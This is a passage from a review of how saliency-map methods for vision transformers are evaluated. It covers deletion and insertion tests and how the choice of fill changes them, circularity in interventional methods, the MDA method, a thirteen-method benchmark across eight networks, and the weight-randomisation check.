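| **Insertion minus deletion, Integrated Gradients** | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | **0.38** |

TIS wins easily with the first three fills, but Integrated Gradients beats it by 0.10 with blur. The same reversal occurs on DeiT-B, where Integrated Gradients leads TIS 0.30 to 0.25 with blur and is far behind with the other fills.

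This may be because Integrated Gradients maps give their highest scores to single pixels scattered over the image. On a black background, these correct pixels give the model almost no information. A blurred background already contains the rough shapes and colours, so the same pixels can add the missing fine detail.

Integrated Gradients also had the lowest deletion AUC with every fill. Englebert and colleagues looked at a photograph of a jacamar, a tropical bird, after 50 of the 224 deletion steps. Integrated Gradients had removed pixels all over the picture, and a person could still recognise the bird. TIS had hidden the bird, though the model's score fell more slowly. The low deletion AUC correctly shows that the model is sensitive to those scattered pixels, but it is less useful for finding out which object the model relied on.

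The comparison between TIS and ViT-CX is more stable. On DeiT-B, TIS led by 0.42 to 0.31 with the mean colour, 0.42 to 0.31 with black, 0.41 to 0.30 with random values and 0.25 to 0.19 with blur. (The published ViT-B figures for ViT-CX are inconsistent. For black, the paper prints a difference of 0.31 next to an insertion AUC of 0.41 and a deletion AUC of 0.14.)

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the problem does not depend on anything peculiar to neural networks. Take a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Replacing pixel $i$ with a fill value $c$ lowers the output by

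$$w_i(x_i - c)$$

Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 0.6 and a weight of 2. A black fill ($c = 0$) lowers the output by 0.9 for the first pixel and 1.2 for the second, so a perfect map ranks the second pixel higher. A grey fill ($c = 0.5$) lowers it by 0.4 and 0.2, so a perfect map ranks the first pixel higher.

Picard and colleagues prove that with a zero fill, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion (hiding one region at a time) all achieve the best possible deletion score on such a model. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the size of the expected change depends only on the weight, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad achieve the best score. Both results are correct because turning a pixel black and adding noise to it are different interventions. Reporting either result as a method's faithfulness without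 specifying the fill is a mistake.

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on a real ResNet-50 with 11 fills. The deletion ranking changed substantially with the fill, and they report the same instability for a vision transformer. The insertion ranking was steadier, but they argue this stability is misleading. About 80% of the average insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from its training images. Almost the whole image is fill at the start of insertion, so maps that quickly restore a normal-looking image score better. Deletion builds up most of its score early, while the image is still largely intact.

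Englebert and colleagues' results conflict with the finding that insertion rankings are stable. On both of their transformers, Integrated Gradients had the worst insertion AUC of 11 methods with three of the fills and the best with blur. The choice of fill can affect the results of both tests, at least for maps made of scattered pixels.

Picard and colleagues looked for a better fill, one that removes information without producing an image that is strange to the model. Every standard fill they tried did better on one of these aims at the expense of the other. Most images made entirely of fill still led the model to predict some class with confidence. Inpainting, as described earlier, tends to paint back the evidence it should remove. Their own fill is an image that a program optimises until the features entering the model's last layer are all zero. It gave a better trade-off, but it is different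 for every model, and the program is not guaranteed to find the best such image.

Izadi and colleagues used only one combination of fills, a constant for deletion and blur for insertion, and did not test Integrated Gradients. CAAP's lead may well hold with other fills, as TIS's lead over ViT-CX does, but their main results are not enough to tell.

### Testing interventions with more interventions

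RISE, ViT-CX, TIS and CAAP rank patches by altering something and rerunning the model. Deletion and insertion tests score the ranking in a similar way, by altering progressively more of the image and rerunning the model. These four methods could therefore score well mainly because they resemble the tests, while gradient and attention methods are at a disadvantage.

One reply is that the resemblance is intended, because someone who wants to know how the prediction would change if parts of the image were missing should prefer a test that removes them. *Learn to Rank* goes further and trains a network to make maps that score well on smoothed versions of deletion and insertion. It defends this as causally grounded because the training signal comes from the model's responses to altered images. That description is fair, but the altered images use particular fills, so the fill problem affects the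 maps too.

The results also suggest that resembling the deletion test is not enough to do well on it. Izadi and colleagues ranked patches by how much the score fell when they removed a 3 by 3 block of patches from the image, which is almost the first step of a deletion test. If circularity decided the results, this ranking should have excelled at deletion, but its deletion AUC was worse than that of CAAP and of ranking by pasted pixels on all four transformers. On CLIP-L/14, the deletion AUC was 60.4 for removal, 43.9 for pasting and 34.4 for CAAP, where lower is better. A deletion test removes many patches one after another, and the effect of removing one block is a poor guide to the effect of removing many when other patches carry the same evidence.

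The circularity objection also applies less to CAAP than to RISE, because CAAP alters hidden states while the tests alter pixels. Tests that removed tokens instead of painting over pixels would not need a fill. But TIS makes its maps by removing tokens, so such a test would be more circular for TIS than the current one.

The objection is strongest when a method searches for a high score, because an optimiser can find a pattern that raises the probability but does not correspond to anything the model used in the original image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checks for this by starting from an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class. On DeiT-Small, unconstrained optimisation induced the target class from the black image in 99.5% of cases, compared with 0.1% under the paper's constraints on the search. The model's output alone could not have revealed that the unconstrained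 search was inducing the class without evidence.

RISE and TIS choose their masks before any scores are computed and then average the results, which makes them much less likely to exploit the model's quirks than methods that use the scores to search for a mask.

### Metric-Driven Attributions

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why researchers do not use the metrics to make the maps, if the metrics are what they use to judge them. Their method, MDA, builds a ranking in two stages:

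1. Start from a blurred image. Try restoring each patch, keep the one that raises the target-class probability most, and repeat until the probability reaches 90% of its value for the full image. These patches go at the top of the ranking, in the order found.
2. To rank the rest, start from a black image and repeatedly restore the patch that leaves the probability lowest. Reversing this order gives the remaining ranks.

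The second stage works backwards because redundancy would leave little information to guide a search that started from the full image. For 196 patches, trying every remaining patch at every step would take 19,306 runs of the model, and Walker and colleagues describe ways to reduce that number.

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the patches, so the team also uses magnitude aligned scoring, an extended test from their earlier work. This test subtracts a penalty when a map's values are out of proportion to the changes in the model's output. In one illustration, a map with an insertion AUC of 0.896 has a penalty of 0.223, for a final score of 0.673. After ordering the patches, MDA chooses values that keep this penalty low without changing the order.

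MDA's maps are sparse. For a picture of an elephant, MDA highlighted little more than the tusks, because they were enough for the classification. An optional setting spreads the scores over all the important patches, but it lowers the result on the tests. Maps that show a small sufficient set of patches therefore tend to do better on these metrics than maps that show all the evidence.

Walker and colleagues report that MDA beat seven other methods by an average of 12% across 12 metrics, on ViT-B/16 and two other transformers. The optimisation did not use six of those metrics, which is the paper's best evidence that MDA does not score well merely because it was optimised for the metrics used to test it.

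The CAAP paper's rerun produced very different results. On ViT-B/16, MDA had an insertion-minus-deletion score of 9.5, compared with 28.5 for ViT-CX and 24.2 for RISE. It scored 5.1 on ViT-L/16 and 7.0 on DeiT3-L/16, near the bottom of the 11 methods on both. It did better on CLIP-L/14 (23.7) and came third on DINOv2-L/14 (27.8).

MDA searches directly for high insertion and deletion scores, so its place near the bottom on those metrics in the rerun is unexpected. Its rankings may fit the exact blur, fill and patch order used in its search and lose their advantage when the test uses different ones. In that case, MDA's high scores reflect one particular test more than the model. Enlarging the map could also hurt, because smoothing a few isolated high scores raises the pixels around them above patches that MDA ranked higher. The rerun may also contain a mistake, in which case it provides no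 evidence about MDA. Running MDA's ranking through both teams' test code on the same few images would show which explanation is right.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers more kinds of network than any comparison above. It applies 13 methods to a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, including Swin and two versions of EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less compute. Every map explains the predicted class.

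The study tested three interventional methods, RISE, LIME and occlusion, which all alter pixels. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, LIME 1.5 and RISE 0.67, while most gradient methods took 20 to 40 milliseconds. The study concludes that interventional methods take far longer without a matching gain. This conclusion applies only to the pixel methods tested, because the study included none of the methods designed for vision transformers that leave out tokens, change attention scores or copy hidden states.

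The gain was mainly in localization. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored 93% in the pointing game, LIME 87%, occlusion 76% and RISE 73%, while the random score was 61%. Because large boxes make hits easy, Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map gets 0.18 on this measure. Grad-CAM, which had a perfect pointing-game score on Swin, got only 0.51 there, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. They applied this better measure only to the gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods, so it does not show how the interventional methods compare.

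The benchmark may also have hurt some interventional methods by taking the absolute value of every score before testing. In an occlusion map, a patch has a negative score if removing it raises the class probability. Taking the absolute value makes that patch look like evidence for the class.

The benchmark's main faithfulness test did not distinguish between the methods. The test replaces random sets of 224 pixels and correlates the fall in the model's score with the total importance the map gives those pixels. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant ($p = 0.57$).

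The settings probably explain this. A set of 224 scattered pixels is less than half a percent of the image, so replacing it hardly affects most predictions. The test also used only 20 sets per image. If a map had no relation to the model at all, correlations calculated from 20 points would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20 - 1}} \approx 0.23$$

Nishankar and colleagues observed standard deviations of about 0.22 to 0.25, so the scores for single images vary about as much as they would if the maps were random. They leave to future work the use of larger sets of neighbouring pixels and more runs, which might distinguish the methods.

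In a second faithfulness test, which removes pixels in order of importance, RISE ranked first on ViT-B/16 and occlusion second, with correlations of 0.089 and 0.079. Both correlations are tiny, and the differences between methods across all the networks were just short of significant after correction ($p = 0.055$).

The benchmark's most informative result is that rankings of the methods transfer poorly between architectures. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two networks rank the methods identically, averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Grad-CAM scored 98% in the pointing game on ResNet-50 but 55% on the larger EfficientViT, below the score of a random point. A method's record on convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on transformers, and results on ViT-B/16 may not hold for other transformers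 either.

Small differences on some networks deserve little weight because the scores may come from far fewer images than the 1,000 the benchmark specifies. For PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT, all 33 pointing-game scores are even whole-number percentages. This would be very unlikely with 1,000 images but is expected with 50, where each image counts for 2 percentage points.

Nishankar and colleagues found that RISE was among the most stable methods when they changed the image slightly, and Englebert and colleagues found the same. This stability is a doubtful advantage because RISE maps are nearly flat before rescaling and so have little structure to disrupt. Attention rollout was even more stable on ViT-B/16, but its map hardly located the object.

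### Scrambled weights

Some tests do not depend on deletion or on object outlines. One, from a 2018 study by Adebayo and others that Picard and colleagues cite, replaces a trained model's weights with random ones, step by step. If a method's map stays the same after the model has lost what it learned, the map did not explain that model and may only trace the edges in the photograph.

Xie and colleagues report that ViT-CX passes this check. This is expected, because randomising the weights changes both the features used to make the masks and the probabilities used to weight them. Attention rollout fails at least the first step, because its map does not depend on the final linear layer.

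Passing this check is weak evidence that a saliency method is accurate. A method's maps can change completely when the model's weights change and still be wrong for the trained model. A noisy method passes easily because its maps change whenever anything else does. The check can rule methods out but cannot rank those that pass. The main evaluations of TIS and CAAP do not include it.

### Synthetic images and human users

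Synthetic images can avoid the fill problem. A program that draws a scene can leave out a bird's beak and draw what lies behind it, so the altered picture has no grey square or hole. FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, does this. Among the earlier benchmarks in Nishankar and colleagues' survey, it is the only one that covers both convolutional networks and plain vision transformers. It includes gradient, Grad-CAM-type and perturbation methods.

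The counting tasks described earlier go further because the designer knows which squares should determine the answer, but more than one map can still be right. Synthetic tests also don't show whether a method that works on clean drawings will work on a cluttered photograph, which has much more redundancy.

There is less direct evidence about human users. Xie and colleagues present the pointing game as a measure of how interpretable a map is, but the only human input is the box that someone drew around the object. A more direct test would be to show people a set of maps and ask them to predict how the model will respond to a new or altered image. If the maps help, these people should predict more accurately than people who saw only the images and the model's predictions. None of the comparisons above includes such a test.
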